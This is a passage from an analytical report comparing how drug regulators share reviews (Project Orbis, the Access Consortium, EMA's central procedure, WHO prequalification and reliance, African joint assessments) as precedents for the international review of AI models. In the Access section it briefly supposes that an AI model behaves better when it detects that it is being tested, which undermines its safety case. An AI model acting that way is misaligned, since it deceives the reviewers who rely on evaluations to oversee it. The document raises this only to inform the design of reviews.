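The most detailed evidence on time comes from Switzerland. *Effect of Project Orbis participation by the Swiss regulator on submission gaps* (Zosso-Pavic et al., 2024) examined all the cancer applications that companies sent to Swissmedic in 2020 and 2021, 31 through Orbis and 41 outside it. The researchers worked at Swissmedic and Geneva University Hospital, so the regulator was partly assessing itself.

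| | Orbis | Other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median submission gap after the FDA | 33 days | 168 days | 135 days |
| Median review time at Swissmedic | 235.5 days | 314 days | 78.5 days |
| Approved by Swissmedic | 20 of 26 (77%) | 31 of 41 (76%) | 1 point |
| Same decision as the FDA | 21 of 26 (81%) | 31 of 41 (76%) | 5 points |

Simply adding the medians in the first two rows suggests that a typical Orbis drug had a Swiss decision 268.5 days after the company filed with the FDA, compared with 482 days for a typical drug outside Orbis. Earlier filing in Switzerland accounts for 135 days of the difference of about 213 days, or nearly two thirds, and faster review accounts for about 79.

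This sum is approximate because adding two medians does not always give the median total. Suppose three drugs have submission gaps of 10, 30 and 200 days and review times of 300, 200 and 250 days. The medians are 30 and 250, which add up to 280. But the three totals are 310, 230 and 450 days, and their median is 310.

Only the 79 days could have come from sharing the work of review, because companies can file early without any cooperation between regulators. A company could save most of the 135 days by filing everywhere in the same month. Orbis encourages this by asking for a submission plan with dates and by offering the closest cooperation to companies that file within 30 days. If an AI developer had to satisfy two reviewers anyway, requiring it to file with both on the same day would close the gap between filings.

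Even those 79 days may not all be due to Orbis. The FDA and the companies picked drugs with striking results for patients who had few other options, and regulators would probably have reviewed many of these quickly without it. Zosso-Pavic and colleagues found both time differences statistically significant, but did not correct for the number of tests they ran. The gap outside Orbis is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for its median runs from 56 to 351 days.

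The short gap lasted beyond the study period. Atiek reports a median gap of 32 days for the 68 Orbis applications that Swissmedic had received by June 2024. Two thirds were for new uses of existing drugs, which had a median gap of 30 days. For new drugs the median was 58 days, compared with 151 days in Atiek's wider Swiss comparison, which covered new drugs for cancer and other diseases.

The agreement figures are much weaker evidence. The two regulators agreed on 21 of the 26 Orbis decisions (81%). At the 76% rate seen outside the programme, they would have agreed on about 20, so the rise amounts to roughly one application. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 25. Swissmedic's *Project Orbis* (2024) nevertheless credits the programme with making the regulators' decisions more consistent.

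### Where reviews became slower

Orbis did not speed up review everywhere. Skerritt and colleagues, some of whom work for the drug company Eli Lilly, compare Orbis drugs with other cancer drugs in six partner countries:

| Country | Change in median submission gap (days) | Change in median review time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | −395 | +23 |
| Canada | −165 | −77 |
| Switzerland | −233 | −120 |
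| Singapore | −39 | −94 |
| Brazil | −90 | +50 |
| Israel | −75 | +2 |

The Swiss savings are larger here than in the Swissmedic study, presumably because the two comparisons cover different years or drugs. In every country except Singapore, earlier filing again saved more time than faster review. Australia still approved the drugs about a year earlier, although its review took longer. In Brazil, slower review offset more than half of the time saved by earlier filing.

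Skerritt and colleagues do not explain the slower reviews. A regulator that receives an application at the same time as the FDA may have to work out more for itself than one that receives it a year later and can read the finished American report. This explanation fits the fact that companies normally filed cancer drugs in Australia long after filing in the United States, but it would need testing.

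Canada might have reviewed many of the Orbis drugs just as quickly without Orbis. Health Canada expects these drugs to qualify for one of its own expedited routes, and its target for a priority review is 180 days, against 300 for a standard one. That 120-day difference is larger than the 77 days by which Canadian reviews were shorter under Orbis. The two figures are not directly comparable, however, because some of the comparison drugs also had priority review.

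The FDA's reviews of Orbis drugs took a median of 215 days, compared with 240 for other cancer drugs. The Orbis drugs also had priority, so the figures do not show that joint review saves the lead agency time. They do suggest that the extra calls and coordination need not delay its decision.

### Benefit, price and public funding

Jenei and colleagues compared how much patients benefited from the 81 Orbis approvals and from the FDA's 163 other cancer approvals in the same period. Patients on Orbis drugs lived a median of 4.1 months longer than patients in the trials' comparison groups, against 2.7 months for the other drugs. The time before the cancer grew or the patient died rose by 2.6 months for both sets of drugs. The two sets did not differ to a statistically significant degree on either measure.

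The study could have missed a real advantage for the Orbis drugs, because only 20 of them and 45 of the others had survival data when the FDA approved them. But it still weakens the idea that Orbis selects unusually good drugs, and it also shows that survival data were scarce at approval.

Mobocertinib, a lung cancer drug, shows that review by a second regulator does not remove the risk of approving a drug on early evidence. The FDA granted it accelerated approval because tumours responded in 28% of patients in an early trial, and the UK regulator approved it through Orbis. A later trial found no clinical benefit, and the drug was withdrawn in both countries.

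Approval also did not guarantee that patients could get a drug. In Britain and Canada, separate bodies advise on whether public health systems should pay for it. Of the 18 drugs the UK had approved through Orbis, six were routinely available in England and 13 in Scotland. In Canada, 42 of the 58 drugs approved through Orbis were available. The median American list price was $20,000 a month, and the advisory bodies often considered the evidence too uncertain to justify the cost.

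Funding decisions also slowed as Orbis grew. In England, the median wait between approval and a funding recommendation rose from 137 days in 2021 to 302 in 2023. The UK's median approval delay behind the FDA fell from 178 days to 145 over the same period, but Canada's rose from 49 days in 2020 to 235 in 2023. A shift from Type A to Type C could produce such a rise, though Jenei and colleagues do not test this.

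Lau and colleagues found much the same problem in Ontario. Among drugs that Canada approved in 2022, those reviewed through Orbis took an average of 604 days to reach the province's public drug list, compared with 625 for other priority drugs. In October 2025 Ontario began a pilot that pays for selected Orbis drugs before price negotiations end. The first nine took an average of 229 days. Most of that reduction came after the advisory body made its recommendation, at a stage that joint regulatory review does not cover.

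### Whether the FDA steers its partners

The FDA runs Orbis, has the largest staff of cancer reviewers and usually decides first, so a smaller agency might adopt its view without meaning to. Skerritt and colleagues write that access to the FDA's expertise can make medium-sized agencies more confident and help them decide earlier. They count this as a benefit, but it would be a problem if the FDA were wrong. Jenei and colleagues are more critical, and report that Canadian payers consider the FDA's standard of approval lower.

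The procedure does little to prevent this kind of influence. Unlike parallel scientific advice, Orbis has no early stage in which each agency works alone. The partners see one another's questions as the review proceeds, and the FDA's assessment is in the shared template.

The Swiss results are the best evidence that partners still decide independently. Swissmedic approved about three quarters of drugs both inside and outside Orbis, while the FDA approved all but one of the same drugs. If Orbis had led Swissmedic to follow the FDA, its approval rate should have been higher inside Orbis. In the Orbis cases where the two regulators disagreed, the Swiss reviewers objected to trials without a control group, a lack of benefit in some groups of patients, or weak evidence on survival. New uses of existing drugs accounted for 11 of the 15 disagreements across both groups.

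Orbis may also have affected the terms of approval, though less strongly. Swissmedic set stricter conditions of use than the FDA for half of the Orbis drugs it approved, compared with about 61% of the others. With only 20 Orbis approvals, that difference amounts to about two drugs. Even if the regulators' terms did become more similar, the figures cannot show whether Swissmedic deferred to the FDA or was persuaded by a good argument.

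Australia looks more like a follower. *FDA first to global follow-on* identifies approvals that matched the FDA's in every respect it examined, including the type of approval, the main trials and the patients analysed. It found five among 18 Australian approvals, one among 28 in the EU and none among 15 in Japan, which was not yet a full Orbis partner. But companies had filed these drugs in Australia a median of 362 days after filing with the FDA, so joint calls cannot explain most of the similarity. The study suggests that it came instead from a separate Australian scheme that lets reviewers use a foreign regulator's finished report. The five matching approvals were no faster than the rest, with a median review time of 394 days against 382.

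If finished reports do make regulators more likely to adopt the FDA's view, critics of Orbis should worry more about Type C than Type A. A Type A partner can challenge the FDA's analysis while it is still a draft, and the FDA may change it. FDA staff told the 2022 meeting that partners' questions had helped their own reviews. A Type C partner can disagree only after the FDA has approved the drug.

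The FDA's influence is clearest in the choice of drugs. Only the FDA or the company's American arm can propose an application, and partners refer companies that approach them first to the FDA. Jenei and colleagues complain that the FDA does not explain what makes a drug "high impact" enough to qualify. A partner can decline to take part but cannot propose a drug that matters more to its own patients. For cancer drugs this does fairly little harm, because a company can still file in any country through the ordinary route. An international AI reviewer with no other way to get models would see only those that the national regulator or the developer chose to show it.

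## The Access Consortium and the EU: dividing one dossier among regulators

A regulator that joins a Project Orbis review early still assesses the whole application. The Access Consortium, a group of five medium-sized regulators, divides the dossier instead, so each agency fully assesses only part of it. The European Union goes further and merges the regulators' decisions into one. Both systems need companies to send every regulator largely the same file.

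### The common technical document

Until 2000, a company that applied in Europe, Japan and the United States had to arrange the same data in three ways. Japan required a summary called the GAIYO, Europe wanted expert reports and tables, and the FDA had its own format. In November 2000 the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes shared guidelines for medicines regulators, agreed on a single format. The current version, EMA's *ICH guideline M4 (R4) on common technical document (CTD)* (2021), has five modules:

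| Module | Contents | Common to all regions? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application forms, proposed label and other local documents | No |
| 2 | Summaries of the data in Modules 3 to 5 | Yes |
| 3 | Quality: how the company makes and tests the drug | Yes, apart from a regional section |
| 4 | Reports of laboratory and animal studies | Yes |
| 5 | Reports of studies in people | Yes |

The numbering is very detailed. Reviewers in Singapore and Switzerland who want to know how long a tablet keeps will both look in section 3.2.P.8. According to RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*, regulators in Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, the UK and the US, among others, accepted an electronic version by early 2025.

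But the guideline covers only the arrangement of the data and is "not intended to indicate what studies are required". Two regulators can use the same format and still want different trials, or different amounts of detail about the factory. A standard format for AI safety cases would have the same limit. It could help reviewers find a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, but they might still disagree about which tests the developer should have run.

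### How Access divides the work

Australia, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland formed the group in 2007, and the UK joined in October 2020, according to Australia's regulator, the TGA. The members ran their first work-sharing pilot in 2018.

A company that wants a shared review notifies the agencies at least three months before it files. It must apply to at least two of them, preferably at the same time, and should give each the same data in Modules 2 to 5. The agencies then divide the modules under operational procedures published by the Access Consortium (2021). With three agencies, one might assess the manufacturing data, another the animal studies and the third the clinical trials. Each agency reviews its own Module 1. The agencies decide case by case who handles a question that crosses modules. If a manufacturing impurity might be toxic, for example, the agency assessing the animal studies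 looks into it.

If the company takes 30 days to answer the first questions, the standard timetable is as follows:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agencies accept the application |
| 90 | Each agency sends the others its report on its own part, and peer review begins |
| 120 | The company receives a consolidated list of questions |
| 150 | The company answers |
| 175 | The agencies exchange updated reports for a second peer review |
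| 195 | The agencies finish their reports or send further questions |
| 225 | The shared work ends |
| 300 | Target for the national decisions |

The consolidated list starts with the agencies' joint questions, followed by any specific to one country, which carry a prefix such as C for Canada. During peer review an agency can consult the original data, suggest more questions, and do extra assessment where its national rules require it. If the agencies can't agree about the data, they can ask for more information and review it further.

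Each agency then makes its own decision, and a refusal in one country does not affect the others. The agencies may consult their own advisory committees and will probably approve somewhat different labels. The company still pays national fees, including the usual fees of the UK regulator, the MHRA.

The decisions are therefore separate, but they rest largely on the same analysis. The agency responsible for a module has 90 days to assess it, and the others have 25 days to check its report. In a three-way review, each agency has two such reports to check. Skerritt and colleagues write that every agency also evaluates Module 2 itself, which would at least give it an overview of the company's whole argument. However, the Access procedures reserve only Module 1 for separate national review.

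How much protection this loses depends on how closely the peer reviewers check the evidence. In the earlier example, two reviewers each independently miss 10% of flaws, so 1% get through when both review everything. If the second re-examines only half of the evidence, it catches 45% of the flaws that the first missed, and 5.5% of all flaws get through.

AI safety cases may be harder to divide than drug dossiers. If a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, that weakens the evidence in almost every part of the case, and a reviewer assigned to one part might not see how far the problem extends.

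### Earlier filing, but little faster review

The Access Consortium had approved 60 new drugs through work-sharing by the end of 2023. Project Orbis has produced more approvals in total, but Skerritt and colleagues note that only a third of them were for new molecules. Access has therefore probably handled more entirely new drugs.

The Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a research group in London, compared Access drugs with other new drugs for 2019 to 2023. Skerritt and colleagues report its results for four of the five members:

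| Country | Median submission gap shorter by | Median review time shorter by |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 374 days | 27 days |
| Canada | 272 days | 5 days |
| Singapore | 347 days | 86 days |
| Switzerland | 257 days | 102 days |

Companies filed Access drugs with these regulators 68 to 93 days after filing with the FDA, compared with 330 to 467 days for other drugs. If the two savings are simply added, earlier filing accounts for about 98% of the total time saved in Canada and 72% in Switzerland.

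Access did not cause all of that. Its rules call for simultaneous filing, so a company that intends to wait a year before applying in Australia will not use it. The companies that use it have already decided to file early, and some would have done so without it. The scheme may still persuade others to apply earlier, because one set of questions is easier to handle than four or five.

Dividing a dossier would shorten the review a great deal only if one team normally read the whole file. Large agencies have separate specialists for manufacturing, animal studies and clinical trials who can work at the same time. If each group needs 90 days, the agency finishes in 90 days whether it keeps all three modules or gives two away. Giving two away frees those specialists for other work, but peer review then adds 25 days. This may be why Canada saved only five days, although Canadian reviews of cancer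 drugs were 77 days shorter under Orbis. Agencies with fewer specialists, where applications wait in a queue, could save more time, which would fit the results in Singapore.

The main benefit may therefore be saved labour. Skerritt and colleagues say that Access saves the agencies resources, but they give no figures, and the savings must be smaller than the division of modules suggests because each agency also checks the others' reports. Skerritt and colleagues also say that the agencies are more likely to reach the same decision, which would be unsurprising when they work from the same reports and would not show that the decisions were better. Outsiders would find this hard to study because no single public database lists the drugs approved through Access.

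### Too slow for COVID-19

Access members exchanged information about COVID-19 vaccines and drugs during the pandemic, but they judged work-sharing too slow to use. The process can take more than 14 months: three months' notice, up to 45 days to screen the application, and another 300 days until the decisions.

The Access Consortium's procedures were also poorly suited to COVID-19 vaccines. Companies must submit a complete dossier at the start and cannot apply for provisional or conditional approval. Many vaccine makers sent regulators their data in instalments, and regulators often granted provisional approval while trials continued. Work-sharing is hard to combine with instalments because new data can change a module that the other agencies have already checked.

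Regulators could share information without dividing the work. EMA let the Australian, Canadian, Japanese and Swiss regulators and WHO follow its COVID-19 assessments through a pilot called OPEN. Each carried out its own review in parallel and attended some of EMA's evaluation meetings. EMA has since extended OPEN to other urgent medicines, but Skerritt and colleagues found no statistics on whether it speeds up approval.

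Access now also has a faster route, the Promise pilot, for serious conditions that have no other registered treatment in the participating countries. It aims for a decision by day 180 instead of day 300. But the company should give six months' notice instead of three, so the time from first notice to decision falls only from about 435 days to about 385. A company can finish its trials during the notice period and may lose little by waiting, but nobody can give six months' notice in an emergency.

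The standard timetable would also be too slow for the waiting period Amodei proposes for AI models. The company receives its first consolidated questions on day 120, a month after even a 90-day wait would have ended.

### Why some companies stay away

Access members require different manufacturing data, and some want very extensive detail. Because the shared modules should be identical, a company has to prepare them for the most demanding agency. If only one agency wants the settings for every production step, a company applying separately could send them to that agency alone, but under Access it sends them to all the agencies, and reviewers in every country can ask about them.

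The extra detail can also cause trouble after approval, because a company that later changes its production process may have to report or seek approval for many more changes. Skerritt and colleagues say that some companies avoid Access for this reason, or leave out certain members. Other companies find it awkward because they organise their regulatory staff by region, while Access has members on four continents.

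In a 2022 survey, companies asked for predictable timetables, simpler procedures and a single set of questions. A single list is one of the main attractions of Access, but an agency may instead send questions about its module throughout the assessment, often in monthly rounds from day 60. Companies have 15 days to answer each round.

### One opinion and one decision in the EU

In the EU's central procedure, the company applies to EMA, whose Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use assesses the drug. EMA relies on experts from the national agencies for this work. For a full application, EMA appoints two committee members, the rapporteur and the co-rapporteur, each with an assessment team, and the company has no say in who is appointed.

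EMA's *European Medicines Agency pre-authorisation procedural advice for users of the centralised procedure* (2026) gives the timetable. The committee receives the first assessment reports by day 82, and other members comment by day 100. By day 120 the committee adopts one list of questions for the company. The clock then stops, usually for three months, while the company prepares its answers. From then on, the two rapporteurs report jointly. The committee adopts its opinion by day 210, and the European Commission takes the final decision by day 277, after the company and member states prepare and check translations of the product information. Including pauses, the scientific assessment usually lasts about a year.

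Most opinions are unanimous or close to it. When the members cannot reach a consensus, the majority view becomes the committee's opinion, and EMA publishes the dissenting opinions with the names of the members who hold them, according to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*. A company that objects can ask for a re-examination, for which EMA appoints a different rapporteur and co-rapporteur. They look only at the points the company raises and cannot consider new evidence.

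The number of decisions is therefore a poor guide to the number of full assessments. Five Access members can reach five decisions after only one of them has fully assessed the clinical trials. The EU makes one decision, but its procedure was designed to have two teams assess the whole dossier first.

### How independent the second team is

EMA still tells the public that the two teams prepare their first reports independently. In May 2021, however, it suspended this for most new drugs to free experts for COVID-19 work. Palmi and Castelnovo explain in *Additional measures to allow experts to focus on COVID-19 activities* that the co-rapporteur no longer wrote a full first report. The rapporteur's team finished its report by day 80, and the co-rapporteur's team added a critique by day 95. EMA kept two separate reports for COVID-19 products, advanced therapies such as gene therapy, very complex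 applications and re-examinations. It also stopped appointing a separate peer reviewer and left the co-rapporteur out of most applications for new uses of existing drugs.

EMA described these measures as temporary, but it is unclear how far the agency has reversed them. The July 2026 timetable mentions reports from both rapporteurs and has no separate step for a critique, which suggests a return to the old system. But EMA's *CHMP assessment report* (2025), the template for these reviews, provides for a single overview and list of questions by day 82 in both rapporteurs' names. The two teams may write separate reports and then combine them, or one may start from the other's draft. A second team still takes part in every full application, but it may not form its first view independently.

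Only one team assesses some simpler products. Generic drugs usually have a single rapporteur, and in March 2025 EMA began a two-year pilot that uses one rapporteur for certain biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines. A copy of a well-understood drug raises fewer questions, so a second full assessment is less likely to find anything.

A second team that critiques the first team's report, rather than writing its own, can spend its time on the weakest parts of the reasoning instead of summarising the same trials again. But it is more likely to overlook a problem that the first team never mentioned. If two teams that have not seen each other's work reach opposite conclusions about a side effect, the other committee members know at once that the evidence is open to dispute. A critic who has read a confident report may raise the same doubt less firmly, or not at all.

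It also matters that a rapporteur is independent of the company's earlier dealings with regulators, because a rapporteur who advised the company on a trial's design may later have to judge whether that trial was good enough. EMA revised its appointment rules after a recommendation from the European Ombudsman, so that it must consider whether a candidate coordinated the scientific advice for the same application.

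EMA has also looked for ways to save time without affecting the assessors' judgment. In one pilot, companies filled in the factual parts of the day-80 reports, much as they do in the Orbis template. EMA's *Revamp of marketing authorisation assessment templates* reports no overall benefit to companies or assessors, although the pilot included only three reports on manufacturing quality. The pressure to save time will grow, because a reform of EU law will cut the assessment from 210 days to 180 and reduce EMA's scientific committees for human medicines from five to two. The transition to the new rules runs until 2028, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*.

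### What a merged decision gains and loses

A company in the central procedure answers one set of questions and receives one decision for the whole EU. Small countries benefit from expertise they could not afford to maintain for every kind of drug. A single decision also avoids the wrongful refusals that would accumulate if all 27 member states decided separately. If each refused 5% of good drugs at random, a good drug would be approved in all 27 only about a quarter of the time. Regulators' mistakes are correlated, so the true figure would be higher, but some patients would still go without a drug because of an error made only in their country.

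The drawback is that a mistake by the committee affects every member state at once. A national agency that would have refused the drug can record its objection through its committee member, but it cannot keep the drug off its own market. Separate decisions also leave a visible warning when regulators disagree, as the FDA and EMA did over aducanumab. Within the EU, a similar disagreement may appear only as a dissent attached to a favourable opinion.

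This trade-off is different for AI. Switzerland can protect its patients by refusing a drug that its neighbours approve, but a country that refuses a dangerous AI model may gain little if the developer can release it elsewhere. A separate decision therefore protects people fully only if the developer needs every reviewer's approval. Two reviewers who share a single decision could still catch many of each other's mistakes if each assesses the whole safety case and records its conclusions before seeing the other's.

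## WHO prequalification and reliance: using another body's assessment

The Access Consortium and the EU can divide work because their members have enough specialists. Many countries have too few assessors to review a new drug in full, but they can use assessments by the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO assesses certain medicines and vaccines centrally, gives its reports to national regulators in confidence, and leaves each regulator to make its own decision. This is the closest medical precedent for an international body and a national regulator handling the same file.

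### How WHO assesses a medicine

WHO calls its central assessment prequalification. According to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026), it grew out of a 1987 agreement with UNICEF, the UN children's agency, that WHO would assess vaccines before UN agencies bought them. The programme now also covers medicines, diagnostic tests, insecticide-treated nets and other products. Large buyers such as the Global Fund, which finances treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, use WHO's list to decide what is safe to buy.

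A manufacturer applies with a dossier, usually in the common technical document format. WHO's assessors check how the company makes and tests the product. For a generic medicine, they also check that the body absorbs it the same way as the original. Inspectors assess the factories in person or by reviewing another authority's inspection report, known as a desk review. WHO carried out 186 inspections in 2025, of which 50 were desk reviews.

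A full assessment of a medicine should take no more than 270 days of WHO's own time, and no more than 720 days including the manufacturer's time. In 2025, 91% of newly prequalified medicines met the 270-day limit and 86% met the 720-day limit.

WHO draws many of its assessors from the countries that later use its reports. The group that assesses finished medicines has 31 experts from 20 countries, including Ethiopia, Germany, Kenya and Zimbabwe. WHO has also hosted 79 fellows from national regulators since 2006. A regulator is more likely to trust a report when its own staff have seen how WHO produces one, but the national review is then less independent.

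WHO organises all this work, but its *Collaborative procedure in the assessment and accelerated national registration of pharmaceutical products* (2018) states in a footnote that WHO "cannot be considered as a regulatory body". Even with prequalification, a company needs registration to sell its product in a country, and only that country's own regulator can grant this approval. WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines* nevertheless tells buyers that products registered with the help of WHO's reports are in effect regulated by both WHO and the country.

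WHO has no legal power over companies, but a company that stays off its list may lose sales to UN agencies and donors. This gives companies a reason to open their files and factories to WHO. An international AI reviewer without legal power would need something similar to offer or withhold, such as the access to chips that Belfield proposes.

The arrangement also depends on money that WHO does not control. Member states' contributions, donations and manufacturers' fees fund the prequalification department. The department has not raised its fees since 2017, although the work has become more complex. It lost 35 experienced staff in 2025 as funding fell.

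### From WHO's report to a national decision

WHO first tested its collaborative procedure in June 2012. WHO (2016) sets out the current steps for prequalified products. The company sends the national regulator the same technical dossier that WHO assessed and agrees in writing that WHO may share its findings. The regulator can accept or decline the procedure for each application. Within 30 days of receiving the company's consent, WHO posts its assessment reports, inspection reports and any laboratory results on a restricted website. Each regulator normally names up to three people to use the site, who must sign a confidentiality undertaking.

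The regulator then has 90 calendar days to approve or refuse the product. This period starts once the regulator has both a valid application and access to the reports, and it pauses while the company answers questions. WHO expects most decisions within 60 days and allows the other 30 mainly for regulators whose committees meet on fixed dates. If a regulator misses the deadline without a good reason, WHO can raise the matter with the head of the agency, but it can't approve the product itself.

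WHO advises regulators not to repeat its assessment or revisit factories that its teams have inspected. It advises them instead to confirm that the product is the same as the one WHO assessed and to concentrate on matters that vary by country. A tablet that keeps for two years in a cool warehouse may spoil sooner in a hot and humid one, so a regulator in a tropical country has reason to study the storage data closely. Regulators can raise serious concerns with WHO, preferably within the first 60 days.

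The regulator may still refuse a product that WHO has accepted, or approve it for different patients or with different warnings. It must report its decision to WHO within another 30 days and explain any differences, so WHO learns of objections that its own assessors may have missed.

A related procedure covers products that an established regulator, such as EMA, has already approved. WHO helps pass on that regulator's reports but does not assess the product again. Countries have 90 working days, or about 18 weeks, to decide, according to Roldão Santos (2025) in *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance*.

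Lenacapavir, an injectable drug that prevents HIV, shows how fast reliance can be. EMA assessed it in 2025 under a scheme for medicines intended for use outside the EU, in which WHO and regulators from the target countries can take part. The manufacturer, Gilead, then applied to 11 African countries through the sister procedure. Zambia approved the drug on 4 November, after 12 working days, and Zimbabwe approved it after 18. Botswana, Malawi, Rwanda and Tanzania also approved it before the end of the year.

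South Africa received the application in March 2025, while EMA was still reviewing the drug, and approved it at the end of October. Roldão Santos presents the case as proof that reliance is efficient, and Zambia did spend much less time on its review. But the two countries approved the drug within days of each other, and South Africa, which used its own procedure, could have acted even if EMA had been late. Parallel review and reliance can therefore produce a second decision at about the same time, provided that the relying regulator acts promptly and the company files immediately.

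### How often regulators meet the deadline

Lenacapavir was an exceptional case, with planning between EMA, WHO and the company that began in 2024. WHO's performance figures give a better idea of ordinary practice:

| Registered within the 90-day target | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | WHO's goal for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products that WHO prequalified | 58% | 69% | 53% | 60% |
| Products that an established regulator had approved | 35% | 46% | 67% | 40% |

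Regulators missed the deadline for nearly half of prequalified products in 2025, even though they already had a finished report. The other route improved greatly, but it produced only 41 registrations of medicines and vaccines that year, so a few quick approvals of one drug could move the percentage noticeably. Lenacapavir alone was registered through this route in at least six countries.

The percentages probably overstate how often regulators decide on time, because they cover only products that countries registered. An application that has been waiting for two years does not count as late until a regulator approves it, and a refused application may never count.

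Companies wait longer than the regulator's 90 days because the total includes time spent answering questions. Roldão Santos reports that the median total for products already approved by an established regulator fell from 110 working days in 2021 to 76 in 2022, rose to 131 in 2023, and was 111, or a little over five months, in the first ten months of 2025. Most participating regulators estimated that the procedure cut about 180 days from their usual time.

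Use of the procedures is growing. Countries made 198 registrations through all of WHO's collaborative procedures in 2025, bringing the total to 1,712. By December, 69 national regulators and the Caribbean Community had joined the procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines.

### Sameness and later changes

For this procedure, WHO considers the prequalified product and the one submitted to the national regulator the same only if they have the same dossier, manufacturing chain and processes, specifications for the active ingredient and the finished product, and essential information for patients and doctors. The brand name, leaflet language and box design may differ.

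The sister procedure is stricter about factories. The company must make the product at the site the reference regulator approved, down to the block or unit. Another factory is unacceptable even if it has passed inspections, because the reference regulator never considered it for this product. The company must declare any such difference, and the country may then be unable to use the procedure.

Companies find that some regulators are stricter than WHO intends. *Reliance into Action* (Colmagne Poulard, Ausborn and colleagues, 2025) reports companies' experience of countries that rely on EMA. Of these companies, 66% complained about extra local paperwork, 54% complained about demands for full, unredacted assessment reports, and about 44% named a strict reading of sameness as an obstacle. Under a strict reading, a regulator may treat identical tablets as different products because of a small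 difference between their dossiers. This caution makes sense, since the regulator may not have the staff to work out which differences matter.

A product that is the same in every country when approved can later differ between them, because companies change suppliers, move production and add warnings. Regulators call each such change a variation. Suppose WHO has prequalified a malaria tablet from one factory, and Ghana and Uganda have registered it. The manufacturer wants to move production to a new site, so it applies to WHO, which assesses the change. Within 30 days of WHO's acceptance, the company must submit the change to Ghana and Uganda if their rules require approval. WHO sends both regulators its findings when the change calls for regulatory action. If a regulator does not object within 30 days, WHO assumes the regulator has accepted the change.

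A country's registered product can still come to differ from the one WHO prequalified. Ghana might reject the new factory, or Uganda might accept another one that WHO has never assessed. The regulator must then tell WHO, which informs the other countries that registered the tablet. WHO also removes that country's registration from its public list of products registered under the procedure and publishes the reason. The tablet can remain legal in Uganda, but buyers can no longer assume that it is the one WHO checked. If WHO withdraws its prequalification, it notifies every participating country that has approved or is reviewing the product, and each decides what to do.

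This part of the system has worked less smoothly than the initial approval. The Developing Countries Vaccine Manufacturers Network, an industry group, wrote in *Steps for CRP implementation* (2021) that managing variations "proves challenging" for medicines. Part of the difficulty is that a company may need separate approvals for the same change in dozens of countries, and it may have to make two versions of the product until the last country agrees.

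Reliance can also speed up the approval of changes. WHO has advised on 28 trials in which regulators relied on another authority's assessment of a change. The trials involved nine companies and more than 77 regulators. Most approvals came within six months, whereas the ordinary route could take several years. Because AI models change often, a reviewer that relied on an earlier assessment would need, from the start, a fast way to handle updates.

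### Joint assessments in Africa

African regulators have also tried to share the assessment itself. In East Africa, experts from Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda, South Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda assess one dossier together and recommend whether to register the product. The recommendation has no legal force, so each country then makes its own decision, which should take no more than 90 days.

Miletic, Adam and colleagues (2023), in *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry*, report that the East African joint assessments of 2012 to 2020 took a median of 372 days. Companies used 170 of those days to answer questions. By 2019 the median for this regional step had fallen to 240 days.

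National approvals did not keep up with the joint assessment. Some countries issued theirs in 60 to 90 days, others took 120 to 180, and in some cases approval took more than 900. A product that spent 240 days in joint assessment could reach one market after about 330 days and another after more than three years. Many companies concluded it would be quicker to skip the joint procedure and apply to each country separately.

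In a 2022 survey by Miletic and colleagues, 83% of the companies that answered said Tanzania issued its approvals on time, and none said so of Kenya, Rwanda or Uganda. The percentages suggest that only six or seven companies answered these questions, and Miletic and colleagues all work for drug companies or their trade association. The country figures are therefore only a rough guide, though they fit the official data.

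Countries that take part in a joint assessment may still ask for their own forms, fees, labels and product samples, and some test the samples in a laboratory before approval. The regional programmes lack dedicated staff, so assessors may have to fit joint assessments around their national work. None of the regional procedures covers later changes to a product, so each country handles those separately.

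Results elsewhere in Africa are more mixed. A joint assessment by southern African countries should take no more than nine months, but the yearly median ranged from five to 18 months between 2014 and 2019. None of the surveyed companies received the southern African report on time, compared with 43% in East Africa and 33% in West Africa, where joint assessments began only in 2019. Still, according to WHO, by the end of 2025 southern African regulators had recommended 211 products since 2013, and East African regulators 158 since 2015.

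Joint assessment of AI models could run into the same problem as in Africa. An international expert panel could finish its review in two months, and the developer could still wait a year for national approval. A deadline for the national decision helps only if the regulator has the staff and legal authority to meet it, and if the joint report answers the questions the regulator must ask under national law.

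### AstraZeneca's trial of reliance

Drug companies can also set up reliance themselves. In 2024 AstraZeneca invited 21 regulators in Asia, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America to rely on EMA's assessment when deciding whether to approve a new use of a lung cancer drug they had already registered. *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot* (Litsiou, Snow and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

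Thirteen regulators joined. Another six received EMA's documents without formally taking part, one declined, and one did not reply. AstraZeneca submitted the applications within three weeks, by early October 2024, and included EMA's full report and the questions and answers from EMA's review. It also offered an online platform where each regulator could see the others' questions and the company's replies. Eight of the 13 agreed to use it, three of them only as observers.

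The regulators asked six questions in total, compared with nine for an earlier new use of the same type. Seven of the regulators that joined approved the drug without asking any questions. Only Colombia asked for more clinical data, on how long patients survived.

Litsiou and colleagues report that the average approval time for all 13 fell from 12 months to 7.7. This figure does not hold up well. Ghana and the Philippines had not decided when the article appeared, so nobody could know the average for all 13. The country-by-country figures give somewhat different results:

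| Regulators | Number | Usual time (months) | Time in the trial (months) | Average saving (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published average for "all 13" | 13 | 12 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| Joined and have decided | 11 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Joined and decided within the trial's target | 9 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Received the documents but did not join | 6 | 7.7 | 2.1 | 5.5 |

The published row does not add up, since 12 minus 7.7 is 4.3. Colombia's reported approval time of 24 months must also be wrong, because only 19 months passed between the October 2024 applications and the article's publication in May 2026. Without Colombia, the average saving for the regulators that joined is 3.4 months.

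Nigeria took seven months instead of its usual three because an audit of the agency held up all its applications. The article records this four-month delay as a saving of zero, which makes the country list look better than it should. This does not affect the article's main claim of a three-month saving, because the averages behind that claim use Nigeria's actual times.

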